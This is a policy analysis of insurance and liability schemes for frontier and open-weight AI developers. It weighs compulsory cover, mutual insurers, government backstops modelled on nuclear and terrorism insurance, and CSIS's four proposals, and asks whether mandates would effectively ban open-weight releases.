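Private insurers cover only a small part of what the largest AI companies could owe. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A catastrophe could cost far more. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and says no private pool of capital could cover such a loss.

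Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price rare disasters fairly well when they have anticipated them, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with disasters they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic.

Insurance for open-weight models is harder to price because a developer can't take back a release after someone discovers a dangerous use for it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards, and comparing that with what is already available. If closed models or older downloadable models offer the same dangerous ability cheaply, the new release adds little risk. An insurer would have to estimate that added risk for a model that strangers will alter in ways nobody can foresee.

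### Making frontier developers insure

Developers have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, so several proposals would require it. Trout compares a narrow requirement with a broad one, which would make many developers and deployers carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Under the broad one, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes wherever the rule allows, spend little effort on each small client, and learn about the risk only as claims come in.

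He prefers a narrow rule for only the few developers at the frontier. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, and could not use captive insurers. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects no insurer to offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if they refuse.

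Both ideas come from American nuclear power. The nuclear mutual requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company ignored warnings, the industry body took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

A mutual insurer could suit open-weight developers, because experts from other laboratories could inspect a model before its release, when a warning can still prevent harm. But members that sell access to closed models would be judging a competitor that gives its models away, and they would gain by demanding a high premium or a delay.

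The narrow rule would also leave out most open-weight developers, whose models are not at the frontier, and all the businesses that run their models. The broad rule would cover those businesses, but Trout's own analysis suggests that insurers would do little to make them safer.

The rule would also have to make developers liable, because the developer of an open-weight model may otherwise owe little that a policy would cover. Trout proposed making frontier developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, meaning liable even if they took care. Victims could claim only from the developer, and its liability would be capped. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful. Under this proposal, an open-weight developer could have to pay for what a stranger did with a copy of its model that someone else had altered.

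Trout suggests that if lawmakers extended the rule to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. But a developer that has released its weights can't count requests to its model the way a closed provider can.

### Compulsory liability insurance after a release

Weil proposes that insurers cover a developer's whole business under yearly policies, monitor it throughout the year, and require fixes for cover to continue. This works for a closed model, since a provider that loses compulsory insurance has to stop its service. But if an insurer drops an open-weight developer, every copy already downloaded keeps running.

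The insurer would therefore have to obtain most of its safeguards before release. It could ask for proof that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, which Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable defences. It could also pay experts to retrain the model for harmful purposes and measure the result. The law would have to require developers to stay insured for years afterward. Otherwise, a developer could buy cover on release day and then let the policy lapse.

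For losses too large to insure, Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. Each would then have a reason to care about its rivals' precautions, and closed developers would have another reason to oppose open-weight releases. He also wants courts to award extra damages after near misses, so that developers pay for disasters they almost caused. But near misses with open-weight models often happen on computers the developer doesn't control, where nobody may record them.

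### The four CSIS proposals

Writing for CSIS in September 2026, Gregory Allen proposed four measures. The nonprofit Fathom, which devised the system of licensed verifiers that he recommends, paid for this work.

- **An incident database.** Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while a law would make them report severe ones. CSIS argues that publishing AI failures gives attackers little help. That is less true of open-weight models, because a published trick for defeating one keeps working on every copy that nobody has fixed. Hobbyists would seldom report anything.

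- **A working group of state and federal officials.** It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it or is silent. This would help small companies that host their own models, since many don't know whether they are covered.

- **A layered backstop.** A backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses above a set amount. CSIS describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million and a fund paid for by the industry would cover the next tens of billions. CSIS would put federal money above these layers.

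- **Licensed verifiers.** These are the independent verification organisations that Weil criticizes. Connecticut's pilot program will verify particular uses of AI, so a company running a downloaded model could apply. A draft federal law would cover only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would leave out many publishers of open-weight models.

None of the four would require anyone to buy insurance, so none would stop a developer from releasing a model. They would mostly help insurers understand the companies they already cover.

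### Backstops from nuclear power and terrorism

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys its own insurance, all operators contribute after a large accident at any plant, and the government acts as a backstop. CSIS notes that this arrangement works for about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas AI models run inside countless business systems. The arrangement suits open-weight models even less, because nobody has a list of the copies. Contributions would also be hard to collect from a developer that earns nothing from releasing its model.

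The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 helps the insurers of people and businesses that terrorists attack. Once the Treasury certifies an event as terrorism, the government shares the insured losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. This arrangement suits criminal misuse of open-weight models better, because the victim's insurer can pay even if nobody finds the criminal or the source of the model.

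A government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance would do little to prevent misuse, however. Trout and colleagues say that the terrorism program works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop could likewise encourage risky releases if developers paid nothing toward it. Lawmakers would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to losses of about $1.4 billion.

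### Would compulsory cover ban open release?

A rule that requires insurance nobody will sell is a ban in practice. If every developer needed $2 billion of cover to release weights, and insurers would sell only about $500 million, almost nobody could release weights without a mutual insurer or government help.

Even where insurers offer cover, its price could stop many releases. Suppose a research institute needs $300 million of cover and the premium is 6%, or $18 million a year. The model is worth $40 million a year to its users, who would get it for free, but brings the institute only $1 million in grants. The institute won't release it, although users would gain more than twice the premium. A company that sold access to the same model could pay the premium out of its fees.

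*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) makes the related objection that broad liability laws implicitly favor closed models because they burden open-weight developers, who can't see or control how others use their models. Gomes adds that one country's restrictions can't contain files that people everywhere can copy. Chinese companies publish many of the best-known open-weight models, and in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies told insurers to help speed up the use of AI and other technologies.

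Supporters of mandatory insurance reply that the mandate can be narrow. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposed requiring developers that release weights to insure against harm above a threshold of deaths or economic damage. Developers would pay a lower premium for a model with no biological ability, and the cost of a man-made pandemic would fall on those who took the risk instead of on taxpayers. Liability alone can't make developers pay for the risk before a release, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* concludes that only regulation can enforce safety requirements before the weights are public.

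Weil accepts that some companies would have to slow down or change course because they couldn't afford the premium, and he thinks this is how the system should work. His argument is weaker for free releases, because the premium reflects the harm a release might do but the developer's income doesn't reflect the benefits. A government or charity that values the release could pay the premium. Mukherjee and Chang similarly think lawmakers should give small firms and open-source projects targeted help with the burden of liability rules.

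A mandate limited to the most dangerous abilities would not cover most releases. For the few it did cover, an insurer's refusal would be hard to interpret, because insurers refuse both risks they can't price and risks they know to be bad. A staged release would give them more evidence. Citing possible misuse, the Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. An insurer could cover each stage separately and use what it learned to price the next. Neither a mandate nor a staged release would affect models that people have already downloaded.
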